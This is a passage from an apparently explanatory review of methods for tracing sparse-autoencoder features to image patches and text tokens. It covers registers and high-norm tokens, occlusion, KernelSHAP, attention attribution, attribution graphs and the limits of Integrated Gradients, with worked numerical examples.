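Early layers fit this description well. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a unit in the first layer that detects L-shaped corners. The unit is active when a corner lies within one patch but not when the same corner is split between patches, so it evidently uses little information from neighbouring patches. The paper also reports units that respond to a patch's position. In early layers, these are active on particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers their activity is more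 diffuse, probably because attention has mixed the position information. Position units can mislead anyone who names features from activation maps, because they respond to the position code that the model adds to every patch vector. For example, a unit for the top row would highlight the sky in most outdoor photographs without responding to the sky itself.

For some features in deeper layers, the most active patch reveals little about what the feature represents. Kim and colleagues labelled one SAE feature "Three" in layer 22 of a CLIP model, which learns from images paired with text. The feature's most active patches seemed arbitrary, but attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The attribution maps are more informative than the activation map, although the name rests on people's reading of a few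 of them. The choice between the two kinds of map is simpler for features of the CLS token, which have no activation map because the token has no position in the image. For one such feature, "Green Image", attribution maps highlighted green regions throughout the scene.

### Tokens in the background that describe the whole image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced a more specific problem in large vision transformers to a small group of patch tokens. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, most output vectors had a norm, or length, below 100, but about 2.4% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They appeared mostly in uniform background areas, at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

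Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on the tokens to find out what they contained. The models predicted the position of a normal token correctly 41.7% of the time, but that of a high-norm token only 22.8% of the time. They also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. The researchers then classified images from a single patch token chosen at random. On CUB, the bird collection, accuracy was 18.6% with a normal token and 84.9% with a high-norm token, not far below the 91.3% with the CLS token. On ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, the difference was much smaller, with 65.8% for normal tokens and 69.0% for high-norm tokens.

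Their explanation is that the model learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If a "blue feathers" unit responds to such a token in a patch of empty sky, its activation map could make it look like a sky detector.

This could also explain the "Despair" unit, whose highest activation was on a patch of bare floor. Han and colleagues used an OpenCLIP model of a size at which Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens, but they don't report the floor token's norm, and ordinary attention could have produced the same displacement.

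Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to add a few tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The model can store information in them, and they are discarded at the output. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patch tokens, and their maps were smoother. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. On one benchmark, the score of a method that finds objects from the patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1. The original remedy required retraining the model, whereas *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead edits the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

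Registers don't stop attention from mixing information between the remaining patches. They may also cause a feature's activation map to be incomplete, since a unit's activation on a register doesn't correspond to any position in the image.

Later studies have narrowed the original claims. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models. They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2, but also found high-norm tokens in some small models, which Darcet and colleagues had linked mainly to large ones. They then compared the 2% of patch tokens with the highest norms to the rest in each model. Classifying ImageNet images from one high-norm token instead of one of the others raised accuracy from 59.2% to 69.5% in a small OpenCLIP model, but only from 55.6% to 57.0% in the small DINOv2, which has no clear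 outliers. In PVT, a transformer that reduces its grid from stage to stage, the high-norm tokens were worse for classification than the others. Researchers therefore can't assume that high-norm tokens store global information in every transformer.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish patches that receive unusually strong attention from patches with unusually high norms, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same. In the second-largest DINOv2, some patches received unusually strong attention from the CLS token even though their norms were ordinary. A map of attention weights can therefore have artefacts that a check of the norms would miss.

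Other work examines which features these tokens contain. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies SAEs to CLIP's outlier tokens to isolate the features that carry global information. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens. They conclude that register features represent mostly high-level concepts, while features of high-norm tokens represent background and texture.

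The second half of that conclusion is poorly supported. Varma and colleagues took the top 2.37% of tokens by norm from layer 8 of the small DINOv2, a model in which neither earlier study found real outliers. Their labels also came largely from a language model's captions of the patches where each feature was most active. If high-norm tokens sit on background patches, these captions will describe background regardless of what the tokens contain. However, they also checked the labels by projecting the activations into CLIP's feature space, and report that the results agreed.

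Their intervention is also inconclusive. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the outlier features. But removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47.05%, so the effect is only weak evidence of which features matter. Varma and colleagues suggest that the model fails once its registers are disturbed too much, regardless of the features involved.

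### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion makes no assumption about where a layer stores information. The researcher runs the original image through the network and records the target scalar φ. They then cover a patch p, run the altered image, and take the difference:

a_p = φ(x) − φ(x with p covered)

Repeating this with the cover at different positions across the image gives a map. The score is positive if the covered part had raised the activation and negative if it had lowered it. If the positions overlap, each pixel gets the average score of the positions that covered it.

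In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this method to measure receptive fields. They trained one convolutional network to recognise 205 types of scene and compared it with a network of the same design trained on objects. For each unit, they picked the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They moved a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels across each image in steps of 3 pixels, producing about 5,000 altered copies per image. The changes in activation formed a map for each image. They centred these maps on the position of the unit's highest activation and averaged them.

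| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width in the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 pixels | 17.8 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 pixels | 37.4 ± 5.9 |
| conv3 | 99 pixels | 52.1 ± 10.6 |
| conv4 | 131 pixels | 60.0 ± 13.7 |
| pool5 | 195 pixels | 72.0 ± 20.0 |

The object network gave almost the same widths. Luo and colleagues later got consistent results using gradients and other networks, so the shrinkage is unlikely to be an artefact of either method. The exact widths are less certain, because a cover of 11 × 11 pixels may be too small to disturb a unit that responds to a large object, and the map would then miss parts of the unit's true field.

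Five thousand forward passes per image take much more computation than one backward pass. But each forward pass computes every feature in the network, so the same altered images can be used to map all of them, while backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each target scalar. For a ViT-B/16, covering each of the 196 patches once takes 197 forward passes, including one for the original image, and these are enough to map all 24,576 units of an SAE like the one Stevens and colleagues trained. The advantage is smaller in practice, because most SAE units are inactive on any given image and few people need all the maps.

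### Random masks and KernelSHAP

Covering one patch at a time fails when any one of several regions is enough to activate a feature fully. Suppose a wing unit has an activation of 3 if at least one wing is visible, and 0 otherwise. In an image with two visible wings, covering either one leaves the activation at 3, so both wings get a score of zero even though the unit depends only on them.

Random masks avoid this by hiding many patches at once. RISE, a well-known example, runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and gives high scores to the pixels that tended to be visible when the output was high. In the wing example, if the right wing is visible half the time, the average activation is 3 when the left wing is visible and 1.5 when it is hidden. This difference of 1.5 shows that the feature depends on the left wing, which covering one patch at a time failed to show.

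KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of cooperation. The Shapley value of a patch is the average increase in φ when the patch is revealed, taken over all orders in which one could reveal the patches. These values have the completeness property, with the fully covered image as the baseline. An exact calculation for 196 patches would need about 10⁵⁹ different masks. KernelSHAP instead samples some of them and fits a weighted sum,

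φ(m) ≈ a₀ + a₁m₁ + … + aₙmₙ

where mᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing count most in the fit. The fitted numbers a₁ to aₙ form the map. With 196 unknown scores, a reliable fit needs at least a few hundred forward passes, and usually many more, because the activation is not really a weighted sum.

A single score per patch also can't show how patches interact. The following table compares the wing unit with a unit that is active only when both wings are visible, again with a value of 3.

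| Feature | Scores from single covers | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Needs at least one wing | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Needs both wings | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

The two features have identical Shapley values, but covering one part of the input at a time distinguishes them. This matters for features such as "Despair", which is reportedly active only when pills and a frowning face appear together. A Shapley map could highlight both but would not show that both are necessary. Using both kinds of map is more informative than using only the one that takes more computation. KernelSHAP is also the patch-covering method that did worse than AttnLRP in the test by Han and colleagues.

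All these methods must replace the hidden part with something. A black cover, like a black baseline, can miss black legs. Blurring preserves colour, so it is poor for testing a colour feature, though it may work for a texture. A square of any uniform colour adds four new edges, which can activate an edge detector. A low score may mean that the patch doesn't matter or that the filling resembled what it replaced. Comparing maps made with several fillings helps to distinguish these cases.

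*SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) points out another problem with masking: heavily altered images may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Random masks are more prone to this than single covers because random masks often hide a large part of the image. With transformers, the hidden patches' tokens can be deleted before the first layer instead of painting over the patches. This avoids artificial edges, but an image with half its tokens missing is still unusual input.

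### Networks whose features see only a small patch

BagNet is a convolutional network that makes its predictions by adding up evidence from small regions of the image. Its layers use so few wide filters that even the theoretical receptive field of the final features covers only a small patch. Nothing outside the patch can affect the activation, so position (i, j) in the deep layer really does describe position (i, j) in the image. If the target scalar is the sum of a feature's activations over all positions, each activation is exactly the contribution of its patch:

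φ(x) = h(patch 1) + h(patch 2) + … + h(patch P)

Computing the map requires no attribution method or baseline, but the map is exact only down to the size of a patch and doesn't show which pixels within a patch mattered. Neighbouring patches usually overlap, so a pixel can contribute through several of them. The feature can still be badly named, for example if a patch-sized "leg colour" detector responds to twigs.

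Restricting each feature to a small patch limits what it can represent. No single feature can detect an object larger than its patch, count objects that are far apart, or compare a wing with a distant tail. Adding up the evidence from the patches also discards their arrangement, so the network would give nearly the same output for a bird and for its parts scattered across the image. Larger patches allow richer features but make the map coarser. Any architecture that guarantees each feature's map stays within a small patch has the same limit, because a feature that combines distant parts of an image would need a larger map.

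Zhang and colleagues try to keep attention while making the prediction additive. Their medical image classifier, SAP-ViT, gives each final patch token eᵢ a weight αᵢ and computes the score of class c as

ℓ_c = b_c + Σᵢ αᵢ (w_c · eᵢ)

where w_c holds the weights for the class and b_c is a constant. The score divides exactly into contributions from the final tokens, but not from the input patches, since attention has already mixed them. To get back to the image, Zhang and colleagues train a second model that estimates which input patches supplied each token's context. They describe the result as approximate and don't claim that it recovers the true causes. One part of the training objective also rewards this model for an estimate that resembles the token's own input patch, which could bias the map towards the token's position, the very assumption that the step is meant to avoid.

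## Tracing a language-model feature back to tokens

Researchers usually show a language-model feature by colouring each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage according to the feature's activation there. This is the text version of an activation map, and it has the same limitation. It shows where the feature is active but not which earlier tokens made it active.

Consider an invented feature that is active on pronouns referring to a musical instrument, and this passage:

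*The violin that my aunt bought in Vienna cracked yesterday because it*

If each word is one token, "violin" comes ten tokens before "it". The feature's activation is 4 on "it" and 0 on every other token, so the display colours only "it", and a viewer might conclude that the feature detects that word. After reading twenty such passages, the viewer would probably notice that they all mention instruments. But the colours wouldn't show whether the feature activates only when "it" refers to the instrument or whenever "it" appears in a text about music.

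A saliency map for the activation on "it" should give "violin" a high score. In most current language models, the activation at a position can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the map can leave out everything after "it".

Features that depend on earlier text are common in attention layers. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of these layers in GPT-2 Small and other models with up to 2 billion parameters. One feature is active on the last word of "blackboard: shared black". It represents that "board" followed "black" earlier in the text, which makes "board" a likely next token. Other features are active throughout a question, or throughout a text about pets.

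### Deleting and replacing tokens

The most direct method is to change a token and measure the feature's activation again. This takes much less computation for a short text than for an image. Replacing each token of the violin passage once takes 13 forward passes, including one for the original.

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated this for the neurons of a small language model. For each text, the program finds the token with the highest activation, called the pivot. It then shortens the text by starting from the pivot and adding back the tokens to its left until the activation reaches at least half its original value. In the violin passage, this would remove only "The", because the activation depends on the second word.

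Next, the program replaces each remaining token k with a padding token. The token's importance is the share of the pivot's activation that this removes:

a_k = 1 − φ(text with token k replaced) / φ(text)

If replacing "violin" lowers the activation on "it" from 4 to 0.4, "violin" scores 0.9.

The program then replaces the important tokens with other words that DistilBERT, a second language model, predicts would fit in the same place. It keeps the new texts in which the pivot still has at least half its original activation. For the invented feature, "guitar" would pass and "suitcase" would fail. This helps check a feature's name, because a high score for "violin" alone doesn't show whether the feature needs an instrument, a wooden object or any noun.

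Finally, the program combines the surviving texts into a graph of the tokens that must come before the pivot, with gaps where any token will do. The graph can predict the neuron's activation on new text. Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. They made each graph from 10 of the neuron's 20 most activating texts and tested it on the other 10. They report that the graphs predicted activations better than two simple look-up methods.

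A neuron is inactive on most tokens, so in a test like this, a graph that always predicts "inactive" would be right nearly everywhere. *N2G* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, therefore reports separate scores for tokens where the neuron fired and tokens where it didn't.

The method can miss tokens that matter. Shortening the text can discard context that was responsible for up to half the activation. Replacing one token at a time misses redundant evidence, as with the bird's two wings. If either "violin" or "bow" is enough to activate the feature, both may score zero. The model that Foote and colleagues studied has an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to a single thing, so their results may not apply to ordinary neurons.

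### Splitting attention by source position

Kissane and colleagues obtain token scores from a single forward pass, without changing the text. They use the fact that attention adds up information from different positions. An attention layer contains several heads. For the token at position t, each head h computes a weighted sum of value vectors v_s from position t and the positions before it. The attention weights A_ts add up to 1. An SAE unit takes the outputs of all heads as its input, so its value before the ReLU is

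Σ_s Σ_h A^h_ts (w_h · v^h_s) + c

where w_h is the part of the unit's encoder weights that applies to head h, and c is a constant. The terms for a source position s add up to its score. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. Suppose the invented feature uses only one head and c is −1:

| Source position | Attention weight from "it" | w · v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 0.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
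| aunt | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| all others | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5, and the constant brings the activation to 4. The scores show that nearly all the evidence came from the position of "violin".

This sum is exact, but it gives contributions by position rather than by word, and earlier attention layers have already mixed information between positions. In another passage, information about an instrument might have moved to a comma before the feature's layer, in which case direct feature attribution would highlight the comma.

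Kissane and colleagues therefore also have a recursive version, which splits the vector at the source position into contributions from earlier attention layers and repeats this back through the network. This requires treating the factor by which normalisation rescales each vector as constant. The recursion also stops at the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, because their nonlinear activation functions prevent an exact split.

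They tested their reading of the "board" feature on real text by writing a rule that finds every place where a token that earlier came before "board" appears again. The feature's strong activations matched the rule closely, though some of the weak ones did not. In a million tokens, the feature was inactive at 68 places that fitted the rule. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because the text contained a stronger repetition of something else. This is good evidence that the feature depends on earlier text, which supports its name, but confirming the individual scores would require a test that changes the source tokens.

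### What determines the attention weights

Direct feature attribution treats the attention weights as fixed, or "frozen", so it assigns no credit to a token that affects the feature only by changing those weights.

In the violin passage, the attention weight on "violin" might be high because of "cracked", which is more likely to describe a violin than an aunt. An earlier layer would have carried information from "cracked" to the vector at "it", which determines where the attention from "it" goes. Suppose that replacing "cracked" with a padding token lowers the weight on "violin" from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the weight on "aunt" from 0.1 to 0.5. The contributions are then 1.6 from "violin" and 0.2 from "it", and the activation falls from 4 to 0.8.

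| Token | Direct feature attribution | Share of activation lost when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| violin | 4.8 | high |
| cracked | 0 | 0.8 |

Both results are correct. "Violin" supplied the information, and "cracked" helped select it. But "cracked" belongs to the driving region, so a map that leaves it out is incomplete.

Splitting the attention weights themselves is harder. Each head computes a query vector q for the current position and a key vector k for each source position, and the dot product of the two gives a score. If both vectors are sums of feature contributions, the score is a sum over pairs:

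q · k = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

A large term would show, for example, that a "breakable thing" feature in the query matches an "object" feature in the key. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports such a split for one attention head on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Almost all pairs of features had an interaction near zero, except pairs that represented the same name or that both represented position. The features came from a dictionary built using known properties of the sentences, and other kinds of dictionary gave less clear patterns.

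Even a clear split of the scores does not directly give token scores for the feature. The head converts its scores into weights with a softmax over the source positions, so the effect of a pair of features on one weight depends on the scores at all the other positions.

### Gradients and relevance at the embeddings

A backward pass from the feature's activation to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, can include the effect of the attention weights. This gives each token a vector of gradients, which the researcher has to reduce to one number. Gradient times input does this by taking the dot product of the token's embedding and its gradient. The researcher can instead use the length of the gradient vector, but lengths are never negative, so the map doesn't show which tokens raise the activation and which lower it.

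With frozen attention weights, "cracked" would get a score of zero. An ordinary gradient can give it a nonzero score, because a small change to its embedding slightly changes the weights. AttnLRP can too, through its rule for attention. But small changes are a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. A vector slightly different from the embedding of "violin" usually represents no word. And if the attention weight on "violin" is already close to 1, small changes to "cracked" barely change it, even if removing "cracked" would change it a lot.

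Han and colleagues tested AttnLRP on images, so its token rankings need a separate test. This could be done simply by replacing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the feature's activation.

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, apply a backward pass of this kind to a clinical language model. They converted patient records into text and trained ModernBERT, a model that reads in both directions, to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls. It was right for about 72% of the records. They trained an SAE on its last layer, estimated how important each SAE feature was for the diagnosis, and carried these values back to the input:

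Φ_k = Σᵢ ψᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂x_k

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, ψᵢ is its importance for the diagnosis and x_k is part of the input embedding. The result is a mixture of feature maps weighted by the diagnosis, so it can't show which words activated any one feature. Setting ψ to 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest would turn the same formula into a feature-level map.

Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a second model to generate maps from a weighted average of six attribution methods. They measured how much these maps changed when the input changed slightly, so a lower score means a more stable map. Adding the SAE lowered the score from about 5.1 to 1.6 for Alzheimer's patients and to 1.0 for controls. It also lowered the maps' sparseness from 0.42 to 0.27, meaning they were less concentrated on a few tokens. In another test, they gave ChatGPT the highest-scoring half of the tokens, and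 it found more coherent clinical information in the maps made with the SAE.

Neither test shows that the highlighted words affect the SAE features or the diagnosis. A map that highlighted the same headings in every record would be very stable. The model that generated the maps was also trained to make them stable and sparse, so good scores on those measures are less informative. The ChatGPT test measures whether the selected words make clinical sense, so a map can score well by selecting words that a doctor would choose but the diagnostic model ignores.

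### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which can trace a feature through both the MLPs and the attention layers. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, small networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a few active features. It also freezes the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at the values they take on the text being analysed.

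With these steps fixed, the computation between active features is linear, so a feature's value before its threshold is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier active features, token embeddings, constants, and error terms for what the transcoders don't reproduce. The graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for each contribution. For the violin passage, one path might lead from the embedding of "violin" to a "stringed instrument" feature at the same position, then to the pronoun feature at "it".

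Attribution graphs get this additivity by holding some computations fixed, so they have the same gap as direct feature attribution. They would miss the "cracked" path, because its effect goes through the frozen attention weights. Freezing normalisation also leaves out the effect a token has when it changes the length of a vector and thereby the scale of every feature that depends on it. Any contribution from an error term remains unexplained.

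Additivity doesn't guarantee that a graph predicts what happens after a change, either. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests this on graphs that connect the SAE features of one layer to those of the next. Most of its SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets all others to zero. A small rise in the score of a feature just below the cutoff can therefore make its activation jump from zero.

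The usual graph cannot predict this jump because it assumes that the same features stay selected. To measure how often this assumption fails, Li used SAEs for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and set one active feature at a time to zero at 512 text positions. On the five public pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases.

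Li then proposed the margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, selected or not, and applies the TopK rule again. The errors below are for one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

| Change | Usual graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| One feature set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| All 16 active features set to zero | 0.631 | 0.670 |

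For a pair of SAEs that used a ReLU instead of TopK, the usual graph's error for a single feature was only 0.075, so most of the error with TopK came from its hard cutoff.

Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. This is probably because the SAE's reconstruction error also changes when features enter or leave the selection, cancelling part of their effect, whereas Li's insertion left the reconstruction error at its old value.

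Li held all other text positions fixed, so the experiment did not test whether graphs trace features to the right tokens. But it suggests caution about using a graph to predict the effect of deleting a word. Deleting "violin" is more like removing all the active features at a position than removing one, and neither graph predicted the effect of removing them all well. Running the model again gives the exact answer and may be no slower. For 48 changes at one position, Li's exact recalculation took 2.93 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and the margin graph took 10.3.

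### Trigger tokens from the weights alone

All the methods so far explain an activation in a particular text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead look for a feature's trigger tokens without running any text. They take the dot product of the feature's encoder weights w with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

score of token v = w · e_v

A high score suggests that the token's embedding would activate the feature. For a feature that detects forms of the word "trust", the highest-scoring tokens might be "trust", "Trust" and "distrust".

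Liu and Deng counted a feature's token list as coherent if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the earliest layers met these conditions, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Averaged over all layers, 8.9% of features met them.

The two Gemma-2 models averaged about 25%, and their rates rose again in the last layers. The token lists from those layers may contain the tokens that a feature makes the model predict, rather than the ones that activate the feature, because Gemma-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. In the larger Gemma-2 model, a feature's encoder weights also tend to resemble its decoder weights, which determine its effect on the output.

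The weights alone also can't show how a feature depends on context. For the invented pronoun feature, the list might contain "it", or perhaps instruments, but it couldn't show that "it" must refer to an instrument in the text. The model makes that connection through its attention and MLP layers as it processes the text, and the dot product leaves those layers out.

Liu and Deng's tests do not establish that the listed tokens activate the features. In one test, they gave another language model the top five tokens of each list, but not the activations. Its judgments of which lists had a coherent meaning closely matched those from their own criteria (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also set features to zero and found clear effects on the next token, but, as they point out, this tests what a feature does once it is active, not what activates it. A direct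 test would insert the listed tokens into ordinary text and measure the features' activation.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses token injection of this kind to classify SAE features. It also reports how much of each feature's total activation falls on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had more than half their activation on those 30 tokens. This concentration is a reason to check whether a supposed "reasoning" feature just detects a few words.

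A feature's activation can be concentrated on one token even when the feature depends on another. The pronoun feature, for example, activates only on the token "it" but depends completely on a noun ten tokens earlier. The injection test is more informative than concentration because it can show whether the token activates the feature without the original context.

### Different meanings in different collections of text

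Even a perfect token map explains a feature's activation only on the texts it is computed for. People usually choose the texts in a large collection that activate the feature most strongly, and a different collection can suggest a different meaning for the same feature.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an older language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated the neuron strongly suggested that it represented song titles. But among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the ones that most activated it had nothing to do with song titles. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that discusses this illusion, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

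One likely cause is that sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. According to the survey, a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. The sentences furthest along a neuron's direction in one region may all be song titles, while those in another region share a different pattern. Calling the neuron a song-title detector would therefore be wrong, even though each pattern is real.

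The usual kind of held-out test may not reveal that a graph has learned a pattern specific to one collection of texts. Foote and colleagues drew both halves of their 20 examples from the most activating texts in the same collection, so such a graph could do well on the second half and fail elsewhere.

SAE features still need to be compared across datasets, because a claim such as "most of these features respond to a few tokens" can depend on the choice of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, features were generally less concentrated on a few tokens in the s1K dataset than in General Inquiry CoT, even for the same model and layer. The top-ranked features may differ between the two datasets, so this doesn't show that any single feature changed its apparent meaning.

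*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends using several datasets, and token-level tests make the comparison between them more precise. If the pronoun feature stops activating when "violin" is replaced in music reviews, and also when "engine" is replaced in repair manuals, then "refers to an instrument" is too narrow a name. The feature may respond to pronouns for any object. Checking this requires new texts from repair manuals, because more music reviews would keep confirming the narrower name.

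## What arithmetic and proofs show about gradient-based maps

A feature with only one or two inputs can be fully understood by hand calculation, so if the saliency map differs from that calculation, the method is at fault. Proofs extend some of these results to large networks, but most concern class scores, so their assumptions need checking before the proofs are applied to an internal feature.

### Features that need both inputs or only one

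Suppose a feature depends on the visibility of a bird's two wings, x₁ and x₂, where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden. The photograph is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). An AND feature needs both wings:

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

An OR feature needs only one:

z = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Both features have an activation of 1 on the photograph and 0 on the baseline.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
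| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Drop when one input is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Gain when one input alone is inserted | 0 | 1 |

The gradient misses the OR feature completely because the feature is saturated: tiny changes to its inputs no longer affect it. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with the one-input function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Many concept scores end in a sigmoid, which levels off near 0 and 1, so a plain gradient may be weakest on the photographs where the network is most certain that the legs are black. Mapping the value before the sigmoid avoids this saturation, but not saturation in earlier layers.

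Integrated Gradients finds both wings but gives them the same scores for AND and OR. Along the straight path, the gradient of AND is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, while the gradient of OR is 1 and then 0, so both average 0.5. Shapley values had the same problem with the two wing units described earlier. The wings are interchangeable in each feature, so any method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must give them equal scores. Completeness requires those scores to add up to 1, so every method with both properties gives each wing 0.5.

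A path that changes one input at a time separates AND from OR. If x₁ rises first and x₂ second, the scores are 0 and 1 for AND, but 1 and 0 for OR. But this path doesn't treat the wings alike, because reversing the order swaps their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry, which they consider an advantage. In this example, symmetry also hides whether both wings are needed or either is enough.

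They also claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy four axioms, including completeness and linearity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated. The original theorem comes from cost-sharing economics, where higher demand never lowers the total cost, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim for paths along which no input reverses direction, by adding an axiom that rules out negative scores when the function never falls.

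*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right about a feature.

### Features with a threshold

Some SAEs use a JumpReLU, which leaves a unit's score p unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose the threshold is 1 and p is 1.2 on the photograph, so the activation is also 1.2. If covering a patch lowers p by 0.3, the gradient predicts that the activation will fall by 0.3 too. But p is now 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 1.2, to 0.

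Integrated Gradients doesn't solve this. The gradient is 0 until p reaches 1, and 1 from there to 1.2, so the scores add up to 0.2 instead of 1.2. The missing 1.0 is the jump at p = 1, where there is no gradient, so adding steps doesn't recover it. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that their proof of completeness assumes a continuous function, and a JumpReLU isn't continuous.

Using p as the target scalar restores completeness. The scores then add up to 1.2, and p is 0.2 above the threshold, so the unit can lose up to 0.2 before it switches off. Li calls this distance the feature's margin. The margin is also useful for inactive units, whose gradient maps are blank. For example, a unit with a score of 0.95 needs a rise of only 0.1 to reach an activation of 1.05.

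A TopK unit's activation also depends on the scores of other units. Suppose an SAE keeps only its highest-scoring unit, and two units have scores of 1.2 and 1.1. If darkening a patch raises the second score to 1.3 without affecting the first, the first unit's activation falls from 1.2 to 0. The patch is therefore part of the first unit's driving region, but a gradient map of that unit would assign the patch a value of zero, even with the unit's own score as the target scalar.

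Li's measurements suggest that such jumps are large. When setting one language-model feature to zero changed which units were selected in the next layer, the units that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations, compared with 5% for units that crossed zero in an SAE with a ReLU. The activation of a unit that entered or left typically changed by 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its score. Lowering a feature by a tenth had less effect, changing the selection in only 19–25% of cases.

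### How the baseline changes the map

Consider a dark-leg detector, z = 1 − x, where x is the brightness of the leg. On a photograph with x = 0.1, the activation is 0.9. Integrated Gradients gives the leg a different score for each baseline:

| Baseline | Activation on the baseline | Score of the leg |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | −0.1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| White (1) | 0 | 0.9 |

All three scores are correct comparisons, but with the black baseline a viewer would conclude that the dark leg lowered the activation of a dark-leg detector. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the output is close to zero, which is white here but would be black for a bright-leg detector. A researcher who follows this recommendation for each feature separately may therefore compare maps with different baselines.

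Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, including averaging the maps for a black and a white baseline, using training images as baselines, and replacing the straight path with one that gradually removes blur from the image. Averaging the black and white maps would give the leg a score of 0.4. This avoids the worst result, but the score no longer comes from a comparison with any particular picture.

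A baseline can also change by accident. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for every picture of a handwritten digit. One encodes brightness from 0 to 1, the other from −1 to 0. Gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, produced different maps for the two networks because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. For a feature equal to the brightness of one pixel, a white pixel scores 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. Plain gradients produced the same map for both networks, as did Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline. Specifying the baseline as a picture rather than a number therefore fixes this failure.

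### Noisy gradients

A feature's activation can change smoothly overall while its gradient fluctuates wildly. Take

z = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

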